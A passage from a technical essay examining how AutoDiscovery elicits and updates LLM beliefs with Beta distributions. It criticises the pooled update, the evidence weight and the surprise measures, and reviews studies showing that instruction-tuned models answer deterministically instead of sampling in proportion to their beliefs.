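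The number of calls affects the weight of the evidence. If the first batch has 24 yes answers out of 30 and the second has 10% yes answers, the posterior mean is 0.62 with 10 calls in the second batch, 0.45 with 30 and 0.17 with 300. The hurricane data, the test and the model's reaction to the test are the same in all three cases.

The size of the dataset enters the calculation only through the model's answers. A correlation across 9,000 storms should count for much more than the same correlation across 90, but if the model says "true" 3 times out of 30 in both cases, the posterior is the same. The weight of the belief, as Li and colleagues use the term, should also differ, but α + β is 62 after every update with two full batches of 30.

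### The lifespan test

Agarwal and colleagues defended the pooled update in their February 2026 revision. They asked whether a language model can do its own Bayesian updating, which would make the explicit calculation unnecessary, and concluded from an experiment on GPT-4o that it can't.

GPT-4o's elicited prior for the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" had a mean of 0.96. Agarwal and colleagues then showed it 50 statements that they had labelled by hand as facts, 25 supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it, to imitate evidence that favours neither side. The mean of the model's own answers fell to 0.51. They describe the model as "completely ignoring its strong prior", contrast this with the human tendency to cling to existing beliefs, and suggest that instruction-following training is the likely cause. The pooled update gave a mean of 0.74, which they consider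 a valid posterior because it still takes the prior into account.

The drop to 0.51 is a real finding, and it is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the later answers alone. The 0.74 is much less informative, because it is close to the midpoint of 0.96 and 0.51, which is 0.735, with slightly more weight on the prior. A nearly equal average of a number near 1 and a number near one half will always be well above one half, so the pooled update would have passed this test whether or not it was a good rule.

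Whether 0.74 is right depends on what the correct posterior was. The experiment doesn't determine that, and there are several candidates.

If the 50 facts are neutral, they are equally probable whether H is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. By that standard, GPT-4o's answer is too low by 0.45 and the pooled update is too low by 0.22. Pooling halves the error because it halves every change in belief, including correct ones.

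One could instead use the Beta distribution from the sampled answers as the prior and count each fact as one observation. Thirty "true" answers would give a prior of Beta(31, 1), with a mean of 0.97. Adding 25 successes and 25 failures gives Beta(56, 26), with a mean of 0.68. That is fairly close to 0.74, but it depends on giving the prior about as much weight as 32 facts, a number set by how many times the model was called. If a prior with a mean of 0.96 has the weight of W facts, the correct answer is (0.96W + 25)/(W + 50).

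| What the prior is worth, in facts | Correct mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.68 |
| 55 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.89 |

On this reading, a good Bayesian would also arrive at GPT-4o's 0.51 if its initial confidence rested on very little evidence. That seems unlikely, since the link between health and lifespan is so well documented. But the experiment did not measure how much evidence the prior was worth, so it can't distinguish a model that ignored its prior from one that had only a weak prior.

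On another reading, both numbers are far too high. H is about a *strong* predictor, so one might expect about 80% of relevant facts to support it if it were true, against 50% if it were false. An even split among 50 randomly chosen facts would then be about 70,000 times as probable if H were false, and the posterior would be below 0.001. But Agarwal and colleagues deliberately picked 25 facts of each kind. A model with this information should ignore the split, while a model without it might reasonably treat the split as strong evidence against H.

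The instructions may also have contributed to the result. AutoDiscovery's belief prompt mentions evidence from prior experiments but not background knowledge. If GPT-4o received the same wording here, an answer near one half would be consistent with its instructions. Repeating the test with a prompt to combine the evidence with background knowledge would help show whether the model is unable to do this or was just following the original prompt.

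The lifespan test covered one hypothesis on one model, GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. Within the range Kawada and Kellis measured, neutral evidence would have moved a prior of 0.96 to between 0.65 and 0.89, so complete neglect of the prior may not be typical. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models generally broke Bayes' rule without reasoning but came close to it with reasoning and code execution, and suggests that outside machinery for updating beliefs may no longer be needed. The lifespan test supports a narrower conclusion than Agarwal and colleagues drew from it. GPT-4o's later answers can fail to reflect a strong prior, at least with some prompts, but it doesn't follow that averaging is the right way to restore it.

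### The evidence weight

The same revision introduced a setting called the evidence weight, w, which multiplies the later counts before the system adds them:

Beta(1 + k_prior + w·k_post, 1 + (n − k_prior) + w·(n − k_post))

With w = 1 this is the original pooled update, and with w = 0 the evidence has no effect. As w grows, the mean approaches the later share of "true" answers. Here is the running example, with 24 "true" answers before the evidence and 3 after.

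| w | Elicited posterior | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(25.3, 9.7) | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | Beta(26.5, 20.5) | 0.56 |
| 1 | Beta(28, 34) | 0.45 |
| 2 | Beta(31, 61) | 0.34 |
| 10 | Beta(55, 277) | 0.17 |

Agarwal and colleagues present w as a way for researchers to set how strongly the data influence the update. Bayes' rule does not require the prior and the posterior to be computed from the same number of samples, although Agarwal and colleagues say that standard Bayesian reasoning does this. The equal batches were a design choice in AutoDiscovery, and w lets the user change the effect of that choice without making more calls.

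The settings guide for the hosted version of Agarwal and colleagues' system describes w as "how much to trust experimental results". The default is 1, and the range is 0.1 to 10. The guide recommends 2 to 5 for relying heavily on the data and 0.3 to 0.8 for caution. Its sample configurations use 1.5 for a quick survey of a new dataset, 3 for a deep investigation, and 0.5 for noisy data.

The weight does fix the halfway limit. Ai2's breast cancer example, in which the mean rose from 0.50 to 0.82, would be impossible with two full batches of 30 and w = 1, since even 30 "true" answers in the second batch would only raise the mean to 0.74. Reaching 0.82 with full batches takes a weight of about 1.9. (The revised method also lets the model decline to answer, and a first batch with few usable answers would be easier to move.)

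An explicit setting for trust in the data also shows users that the posterior depends on an arbitrary choice, which is less obvious when the number of calls determines that trust. The February revision acknowledges that a larger w can produce a larger shift from qualitatively similar evidence, and divides each shift by the largest one the settings allow so that users can compare runs.

But the user sets w once for a run of up to 500 experiments. A regression on thousands of patients and a comparison within a subgroup of 20 therefore get the same weight, although a likelihood would capture the difference between them. Choosing 0.5 for noisy data is a reasonable precaution for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't help distinguish the good tests from the bad ones within it. In the running example, w = 1.6 happens to reproduce the Bayes' rule answer of 0.37. If the result had been a hundred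 times as probable under "false" as under "true", Bayes' rule would have given 0.03, and no value of w could have matched that because the mean can't fall below the later share of 0.10.

Weighting the later answers by w still assumes a single θ. Raising w reduces double counting only by reducing the influence of the first batch, so the rule approaches the "later answers only" rule that the lifespan test was meant to discredit. A high weight also makes the distribution narrower than the answers justify. The model gave only 30 answers after seeing the evidence, but the result is Beta(55, 277), which has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is what 300 later calls would have produced.

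In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues measured belief change without pooling. They averaged the model's graded answers before and after it saw the evidence and took the difference, which they preferred because it was simple and easy to interpret. When they wanted the model to take earlier discoveries into account, they told it to use both its prior knowledge and the evidence, and to trust whichever was more relevant or convincing. Leaving the model to combine the two avoids counting the prior twice, but doesn't protect against a model that drops its prior, as GPT-4o did. They counted a shift of 0.3 or more as a surprise, so the lifespan result, a fall of 0.45 on evidence chosen to be neutral, would qualify. It would not have qualified under the pooled update, because 0.74 is still above one half.

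## Measuring how far belief has moved

The pooled update leaves the experimenter with two Beta distributions, and the search needs a single number for the difference between them. In 2025 Agarwal and colleagues used Bayesian surprise, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL(posterior ‖ prior) = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ

The logarithm compares the two distributions' densities at each value of θ, and the integral averages these logarithms, weighted by the posterior density. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Itti and Baldi's "wow" uses base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 wows.

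For two Beta distributions the integral has an exact solution, which *Beta Diffusion* (2023), a paper on generative modelling, derives in an appendix. With Beta(a, b) as the posterior and Beta(c, d) as the prior, it is

KL = ln B(c, d) − ln B(a, b) + (a − c)[ψ(a) − ψ(a + b)] + (b − d)[ψ(b) − ψ(a + b)]

B is the beta function, the constant that makes each density integrate to 1. For whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. The digamma function, ψ, is the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. For a whole number m, ψ(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) − 0.577. The first bracket is the average of ln θ under the posterior, and the second is the average of ln(1 − θ). Under the pooled update with w = 1, a − c and b − d are the numbers of "true" and "false" answers in the second batch.

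In the running example, the number of "true" answers falls from 24 out of 30 to 3 out of 30, so the prior is Beta(25, 7) and the posterior is Beta(28, 34). The beta-function terms contribute −16.728 + 43.127 = 26.399. The 3 later "true" answers contribute 3 × (−0.805) = −2.414, and the 27 later "false" answers contribute 27 × (−0.607) = −16.402. The total is 7.58 nats, or about 11 wows. This means that the posterior density is about 2,000 times the prior density, taking a geometric average over the posterior.

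For a model that goes from 30 "true" answers to none, the distributions are Beta(31, 1) and Beta(31, 31). The log ratio of the beta functions is 39.989. The "true" term is zero because a and c are both 31, and the "false" term is 30 × (−0.701) = −21.038. The sum gives a divergence of 18.95 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the running example gives 16.9 nats instead of 7.58. Rounding can also cause errors, because large terms nearly cancel. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) warns that software using the standard formula can return negative values, even though the true divergence is never negative. With batches of 30, the rounding error is far too small to matter.

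### More calls, more surprise

A bigger problem is that the divergence depends heavily on the number of calls. If the experimenter makes 300 calls per batch instead of 30, and the shares of "true" answers are still 80% and 10%, the divergence rises from 7.58 to about 77 nats, while the change in the mean hardly moves, from −0.33 to −0.35. The divergence rises because the prior is narrower, which makes nearly the same posterior mean far more extreme relative to it. A reader therefore can't interpret "7.58 nats" without knowing the number of calls.

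Extra answers narrow the posterior even when the share of "true" answers stays the same, but this adds comparatively little to the divergence. If the model answers "true" 24 times in each of the two batches of 30, the divergence is 0.09 nats.

### The crossing rule

The surprisal mark uses a different test. Agarwal and colleagues record a surprisal if

(posterior mean − 0.5) × (prior mean − 0.5) ≤ 0

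and the two means differ. The product is negative when the means are on opposite sides of 0.5, and zero when one of them is exactly 0.5. The second condition excludes the case where both are.

The mark is 1 if the divergence is above zero and the means satisfy this test. Two different distributions always have a positive divergence, so the mark depends only on the test on the means. The original search used only this yes/no mark as its reward, so a divergence of 19 nats received the same reward as one of 0.1 if both passed the test.

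With two full batches and w = 1, the posterior mean is (1 + k_prior + k_post)/(2 + 2n). Setting this to be no more than one half gives the condition mentioned earlier,

k_prior + k_post ≤ n

so for a prior above one half, the "false" answers after the evidence must at least equal the "true" answers before it. For a prior below one half, the inequality is reversed.

| "True" answers before | Most "true" answers after that still count | KL at that point (nats) |
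|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 24 | 6 | 5.66 |
| 28 | 2 | 12.87 |
| 30 | 0 | 18.95 |

When the model starts out more confident, its reversal has to be closer to unanimous to count. The complete reversal in the last row ends at a mean of exactly 0.5, so it counts only because the rule uses "≤" rather than "<". This requirement is awkward in a system for finding surprises, because most people would call the reversal of a firm belief surprising.

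At the other extreme, a prior mean of exactly 0.5 makes the product zero regardless of the later answers. With 30 calls per batch, the system records a surprisal if 15 answers are "true" before the evidence and 16 after it. If a model says "true" with probability 0.5 on every call and the evidence has no effect on it, about 35% of hypotheses would still count as surprisals by chance.

The table also bears on a pattern that Agarwal and colleagues found. Among surprisals, the divergence was lower when the model moved towards a hypothesis than when it moved away from one. They suggest that confirming a hypothesis may require more evidence than refuting it. The formula is symmetric, since going from 6 "true" answers to 27 gives the same 7.58 nats as going from 24 to 3, so the difference must come from the counts. The model's initial "false" leanings may have been milder than its "true" ones,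 which would produce this pattern because milder priors cross 0.5 at a lower divergence. Plotting the prior means for each direction would help settle the question.

### The February 2026 changes

In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the absolute change in the mean, which they considered sufficient for their purposes and easier to interpret. They also replaced the yes/no reward, which discarded information from the many hypotheses that fell close to the threshold for a surprisal. The new reward was the size of the change divided by that threshold, so the size of a belief change affected the search for the first time. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a shift of 0.19 would now earn 0.95 instead of nothing.

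Measuring the size of a shift in belief requires a scale, so Agarwal and colleagues divide each shift by the largest one that the run's settings allow. That maximum depends on the starting distribution, the number of calls and the evidence weight w.

Their derivation imagines the most extreme case. Start from Beta(α, β) and let the first batch contain r usable answers, all "true". The mean is then (α + r)/(α + β + r). Next, let all n answers in the second batch be "false", which adds t = w × n to the second parameter. The mean falls to (α + r)/(α + β + r + t), and the size of the drop is

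t(α + r) / [(α + β + r)(α + β + r + t)]

The number r can be smaller than n because the revised method lets the model decline to answer. A larger r, meaning more "true" answers in the first batch, raises the prior mean and so gives it further to fall, but it also gives the prior more weight, so later answers move it less. The drop is therefore largest at an intermediate value of r.

To find it, write u for α + β + r, the total weight of the prior, and d for the smaller of α and β. (If α is smaller, the extreme case runs from "false" to "true" instead.) The shift becomes t(u − d)/[u(u + t)]. Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives u² − 2du − dt = 0, which has the positive solution

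u = d + √(d(d + t))

Substituting this back gives the maximum:

(√(d + t) − √d) / (√(d + t) + √d)

If the solution for u requires fewer than 0 or more than n first-batch answers, the system uses the nearest possible value. With a flat start and n = 30, this happens only when w is above 32, and the hosted version limits w to 10.

With Beta(1, 1), n = 30 and w = 1, the square root of 31 is 5.57, so u is 6.57 and the bound is 4.57/6.57, or about 0.695. The corresponding r is 4.57, which rounds to 5. If a model answers "true" 5 times, declines 25 times and then answers "false" 30 times, its distribution goes from Beta(6, 1) to Beta(6, 31), and the mean falls from 0.857 to 0.162. If it answers "true" in all 30 of the first calls, the mean can fall by at most 0.469, from 0.969 to 0.5. With batches of 8, the bound is 0.5, reached with 2 usable answers in the first batch.

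*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes a related weakness of Bayesian surprise in general. As data accumulate, an observer becomes "stubborn" and may overlook rare but meaningful anomalies. In AutoDiscovery, the stubbornness comes from the number of usable answers in the first batch, so it can occur even if no data about the hypothesis have accumulated.

The normalisation does not fully achieve its purpose. Here is the running example, 24 "true" answers before and 3 after, under three evidence weights.

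| w | Shift in the mean | Bound | Shift ÷ bound | Largest shift with 30 usable prior answers | Shift ÷ that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.083 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.695 | 0.47 | 0.469 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.616 | 0.891 | 0.69 | 0.875 | 0.70 |

The model gave identical answers in all three rows, but the normalised score ranges from 0.18 to 0.69. The bound assumes the number of usable prior answers that allows the largest shift. That number is 1 when w is 0.1 and about 16 when w is 10, but the model here gave 30. Dividing instead by the largest shift possible with the actual number of usable answers gives 0.70 every time, because the weight cancels out. This would make runs with different weights comparable. At the default weight of 1, it would also remove the advantage of hypotheses on which the model often declines to answer, since a hypothesis with 30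 usable prior answers can score no higher than 0.67 under the current bound.

### Dropping the Beta distribution

In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used a simpler measure they call empirical surprisal, which is the difference between the average scores before and after the evidence. Its threshold is a difference of 0.3 in either direction. It doesn't require a Beta distribution, though one could still be derived from the answers.

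If the only answers are "true" and "false", scored 1 and 0, the result is the change in the frequency of "true" answers. In the running example, this is a fall of 0.70. The measure needs no starting distribution or evidence weight, and it doesn't average old answers with new ones. It also keeps the direction of the change, which the divergence discards. Ai2 tracks direction in the hosted version because evidence against conventional wisdom can be especially valuable.

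The threshold also produces fewer false alarms around 0.5. For the evenly divided model that ignores the evidence, two batches of 30 yes/no answers differ by 0.3 or more only about 3% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 35% under the crossing rule. The threshold's rate depends on batch size, and rises to 21% with 8 answers per batch. Unlike a Beta distribution, a difference of averages doesn't show how many answers went into it, so anyone using the new measure has to report that number separately or add an error bar.

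The difference of averages doesn't change when the model's confidence changes but its average belief stays the same. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* places Bayesian surprise among the measures that require an observer's whole distribution of belief, because it can't be computed from a single prediction. If the model declines 28 of the first 30 questions and answers yes once and no once, then answers yes 15 times and no 15 times after reading a careful study, the prior is Beta(2, 2) and the posterior is Beta(17, 17). The divergence is 0.68 nats, but the difference of averages is zero. How much this matters depends on the design of the experiment. When the model must always answer, the width of the distribution reflects only the number of calls, so it is better to ignore it.

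Shifts of the same size can also require very different amounts of evidence, and a smaller shift can require more. Under Bayes' rule, moving a belief from 0.65 to 0.35 takes evidence that favours "false" by about 3.4 to 1, while moving it from 0.99 to 0.80 takes evidence of about 25 to 1. Yet only the first shift, of 0.30, counts as a surprisal; the second is 0.19. A difference of averages also depends on whether belief is expressed as probabilities or odds. The KL divergence has the same value on any scale, which is partly why Itti and Baldi chose it.

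The divergence's sensitivity near 0 and 1 may be misleading, though. The divergence is largest when the first batch is unanimous, but 30 "true" answers might come from a model that is 99% sure or from one that is 60% sure and always gives the answer it considers more likely. For the second kind of model, most of the 19 nats would be an artefact of how it chooses its answers.

### The measures side by side

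The following cases all use two full batches of 30 yes/no answers and w = 1. The normalised column is the size of the pooled shift divided by 0.695.

| "True" before → after | KL (nats) | Crosses or reaches 0.5 | Pooled mean shift | Normalised | Difference of averages | At least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 → 3 | 7.58 | yes | −0.33 | 0.47 | −0.70 | yes |
| 30 → 0 | 18.95 | yes | −0.47 | 0.67 | −1.00 | yes |
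| 30 → 1 | 17.98 | no | −0.45 | 0.65 | −0.97 | yes |
| 30 → 20 | 4.11 | no | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.33 | yes |
| 15 → 27 | 2.70 | yes | +0.19 | 0.28 | +0.40 | yes |
| 15 → 16 | 0.11 | yes | +0.02 | 0.02 | +0.03 | no |
| 10 → 0 | 2.59 | no | −0.17 | 0.24 | −0.33 | yes |
| 24 → 24 | 0.09 | no | +0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | no |

The crossing rule performs worst here, because a move from 15 to 16 counts as a change in belief under the rule but a move from 30 to 1 does not. The divergence and both measures based on averages give a larger value for the move from 30 to 1.

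Of two other changes, going from 30 to 20 has the higher divergence, but going from 15 to 27 shifts the mean more. Neither measure is therefore a rescaled version of the other, and replacing one with the other under a continuous reward can change which hypotheses a search pursues.

In the 10 → 0 case, most of the model's answers were already against the hypothesis before the evidence, and all of them were afterward. The 0.3 threshold flags this as a surprisal, although many people would call it a confirmation. The crossing rule excludes such cases by design. To keep that exclusion, a system could require both a change of side and a minimum difference.

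All of these measures use the same two counts and the batch size. Publishing those counts for each hypothesis would let readers apply whichever measure they prefer and check whether a reported surprise depends on the measure chosen.

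## Whether the share of "true" answers tracks a degree of belief

The share of "true" answers measures belief only if a model that assigns H a probability of 75% answers "true" about 75% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. The alternative is a threshold model, which always answers "true" if its belief is above one half and "false" if it is below.

Training can give a model a reason to use a threshold. Suppose H really does have probability b, and the model says "true" with probability p. Its chance of answering correctly is

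bp + (1 − b)(1 − p)

Suppose a model gives a statement probability b of being true, answers "true" with probability p, and earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Its expected score is bp + (1 − b)(1 − p). This is linear in p, so unless b is exactly one half, the model scores best by always giving the likelier answer. If b is 0.75, for example, always answering "true" has an expected score of 0.75, while answering "true" 75% of the time has an expected score of 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625.

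Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, uses a different score. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a share q of similar passages continue with "true", the average penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A freshly pretrained model therefore has a reason to match, although it matches how often people write "true" in such a place, which may differ from how often they are right. The later stages that turn it into an assistant, known together as post-training, often reward single answers that a person or an automatic check has judged to be good. Those rewards favour a threshold.

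### How temperature sharpens the answers

Even if a model's share of "true" answers matched its degree of belief at temperature 1, the share would be wrong at 0.7, the temperature AutoDiscovery uses. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a token probability of 0.75 becomes 0.83 at temperature 0.7 and 1 at temperature 0.

The table shows the chance of a "true" answer for a model whose token probability at temperature 1 equals its belief.

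| Temperature | Belief 0.55 | Belief 0.60 | Belief 0.75 | Belief 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.996 | 0.99998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter can undo mild sharpening by raising the observed odds to the power T, the sampling temperature. For example, 25 "true" answers out of 30 give odds of 5 to 1. At T = 0.7, the correction reduces these to about 3.1 to 1, which corresponds to a belief of 0.76. AutoDiscovery doesn't make this correction. The correction would fail if the answers were unanimous, because odds of infinity or zero stay the same when raised to the power T. It also doesn't apply to models that reason before answering, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning as well as the verdict.

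Training can sharpen a model's token probabilities as a low temperature does, so a model might behave at temperature 1 as the table's third row describes. It would answer "false" about once in 244 calls if its belief were 0.75, and about once in 59,000 if its belief were 0.90. Thirty calls would almost never distinguish these two beliefs.

### The authors' own account of overestimation

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues raised a related worry by imagining a model whose mean belief in a hypothesis is 0.75. The model is more likely to say "true" than "false" in each call, and the calls are independent, so they expect the resulting distribution to systematically overestimate the belief.

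That conclusion doesn't follow. If each answer is independently "true" with probability 0.75, then 30 answers contain 22.5 "true" answers on average, which is a share of 0.75. The count has a standard deviation of 2.4, and the errors fall on both sides. The flat starting distribution pulls the average prior mean slightly below the belief, to 0.73. The argument would work for a majority vote, because "true" would win a vote among 30 such answers more than 99% of the time, but AutoDiscovery uses the count of "true" answers.

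Overestimation requires the further premise that the model says "true" at a rate higher than its degree of belief in H. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the rate somewhat, turning a belief of 0.75 into a rate of 0.83, and a threshold would raise it much more. With that premise, the worry about overestimation is justified but incomplete, because sharpening pushes estimates away from one half in both directions. At the same temperature, a belief of 0.25 comes out too low, at 0.17.

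Agarwal and colleagues blame the lack of options between "true" and "false", so they moved to five graded answers. Their explanation makes sense for a threshold model, which would give the same answer in every sample if its degree of belief were 0.75, but not for a matching model, which would answer "true" in about 75% of samples.

### Sixteen questions about the same case

Testing whether a model's share of "true" answers matches its degree of belief requires a measure of that belief other than a count of yes/no answers. Smolin and Wilder constructed one using 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments, where the question was whether condition A had produced a higher average than condition B.

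Nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a choice among five graded options, and 13 asked for a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decision prompts set a probability cut-off. Some stated it directly, such as an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Others offered a bet, or stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, with numbers that implied the same cut-off.

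Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single number z for each case, the latent belief, that would account for the model's responses as well as possible. They fixed its scale so that z equals the probability the model would write down on average. For the yes/no decisions they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = a + s × log-odds of z

This formula covers both ways of answering. A matching model has a = 0 and s = 1, and sampling it at temperature 0.7 would raise s to about 1.4. As s grows, the curve approaches a step where the log-odds of z equal −a/s.

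Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. For the most capable models, a latent belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and one inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. When they plotted the share of "yes" decisions against z, the curve rose gradually and unevenly for weaker models and came closer to a step as the models got stronger.

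Each model gave one response per prompt and case, at temperature 1 and after writing out its reasoning. The curves therefore average over many cases with similar beliefs, whereas AutoDiscovery averages over many answers to one case. An average of probabilities can be close to 1 only if nearly all of them are, so where a strong model's curve is near 1, the model would answer "yes" to most of those cases almost every time if asked repeatedly. A gradual curve is harder to interpret, because the model might answer each case partly at random, or answer every case consistently but with a cut-off that varies from case to case.

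The share of "true" answers also depends on the cut-off, the probability above which the model answers "true". The strongest model came closest to using the cut-offs in its instructions, while weaker ones often required a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet. AutoDiscovery's prompt doesn't specify a cut-off. One half is the obvious choice, but the prompt also tells the model to be critical, which might lead it to use a higher one. A model that considers H 60% likely could then answer "false" all thirty times.

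This trend is a problem for boolean sampling, because the counts become less informative as models get better at acting on their beliefs. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever its belief is above one half. If evidence lowers its belief from 0.95 to 0.55, it answers "true" in all 30 samples both before and after. A much smaller drop, from 0.55 to 0.45, takes the count from 30 to 0, which is the largest change the method can record and would give a Bayesian surprise of 18.95 nats.

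Threshold models are less of a problem for AutoDiscovery's original surprisal mark than for the measures of size. The mark depends only on whether belief has reached or crossed one half, and a threshold model's answers show whether it has. But the pooled update makes the mark fragile, because if a model starts with 30 "true" answers out of 30, even one later "true" answer prevents the mark.

### Reasoning before the answer

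A threshold model can still give mixed answers if it reasons first, since different lines of reasoning may leave it with different beliefs. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation among the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning.

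If the model answers "true" whenever a line of reasoning leaves it with a belief above one half, the share of "true" answers is the share of lines of reasoning that lead to such a belief. This share depends on both the average belief and how much the beliefs vary. The next table assumes that the beliefs follow a bell curve around their average.

| Average belief | Standard deviation 0.05 | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
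|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If a model's average belief is 0.60, its share of "true" answers can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.98, depending on how consistently it reasons. The 0.75 share comes from a model whose reasoning varies a lot, but it could be mistaken for an average belief of 0.75. Changing how long the model reasons could alter the share without altering the average belief. In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5-mini at a low reasoning setting because more reasoning brought diminishing returns for its cost.

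In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) compared how newer models answer immediately and after reasoning. The models played a version of matching pennies, in which two players choose at the same time and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. A player who always makes the same choice is easy to exploit. For each prompt, Foster collected 40 separate replies from open-weight models and 10 from commercial ones.

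With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B rarely varied its answer. In the two versions of the game where one of its prizes was larger than the others, it chose the action that could win that prize in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 prompts. In the third version, where the payoffs gave it no reason to prefer either action, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same in 348 to 355 of 360 replies each. Without reasoning, Gemma 4's answers were less uniform, and it chose the first-listed action 78% of the time. Neither mode produced the even split that the game calls for.

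Foster swapped the order of the actions in half of the prompts, so the overall shares in that even version came out close to one half. Anyone who saw only those totals might have thought the models were mixing their choices. AutoDiscovery has the opposite problem, because its prompt always lists "true" before "false". A reasoning model that assigns H a probability of about one half might answer "true" every time because it is listed first, and the method would record near-certainty.

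### Models that can't follow a stated probability

Several studies have tested a simpler skill than judging a hypothesis. The prompt states a probability distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and the model has to choose one option per call so that its answers over many calls match those proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran this test on GPT-4o, which was also AutoDiscovery's main model. They made 200 calls at temperature 1, and GPT-4o chose A every time. When they reversed the proportions, it chose B every time. GPT-4o evidently used the proportions to decide which option to give rather than how often to give it.

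GPT-4o's log probabilities for the two options differed by 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Even at 2, GPT-4o would give the less likely option only about once in 1,600 calls.

Yet GPT-4o could describe the distributions accurately. Jang and colleagues asked it for either a list of 20 draws in a single reply or the probabilities themselves. They measured the error by total-variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. With two options, this is the difference between the requested and actual shares of either option. Across five targets, the average error was 0.03 for the lists, 0.03 for the stated probabilities and 0.52 for draws made in separate calls. The draws in the lists came in nearly the same order each time, so they were not really random either.

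Prompts that asked GPT-4o to reason through the draw helped little, with average errors of 0.43 and 0.48. With one of these prompts, GPT-4o had to make up a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number was below 0.70. Its numbers for the 70/30 task clustered around 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so it chose A every time even though it followed the procedure correctly.

To find out where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training.

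| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

Every stage of post-training made the sampling worse. Further training on large amounts of text did not have this effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the pretrained Qwen2.5. Its error was 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the pretrained model and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues also added fractions of the weight change from instruction training to the pretrained Qwen2.5. In this run, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 1.25 times the change.

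We would expect this if rewarding models for single good answers teaches them to repeat the best one, which is also how Jang and colleagues explain it. But there are exceptions, including one in the two-option case that most resembles boolean sampling. On the 70/30 target, instruction training reduced the error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.15 to 0.02. It raised the errors of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to 0.30, which means they gave the same answer every time. The OLMo-2 stages also build on one another, so the table can't separate the effect of each kind of training.

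Jang and colleagues gave the 70/30 task to five other models, again with 200 calls each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most frequent answer in 100% of calls, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in 99%, Llama 3.3 70B in 83% and GPT-5.4 in 77%. GPT-5.4 was fairly close to the 70% target but did badly on some targets with more options.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 calls at each of a range of probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2% of calls when the target was 45%. Plotted against the target, its share of "1" answers was nearly a step function at 50%, even at temperature 2, and seven other models behaved the same way. At a target of exactly 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred certain words, such as "sun" over "moon", but it stopped giving the preferred word when that word's target was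 lowered to 49%.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on coin flips with 101 different probabilities of getting a 1. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama 3.1 70B produced too many 1s and missed the target probability by 0.25 on average. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the average error was 0.12. Xiao and colleagues also had the models write explanations of up to about 500 words before answering. Longer explanations made Llama slightly more accurate but did not consistently improve the other models tested, and some of the errors grew.

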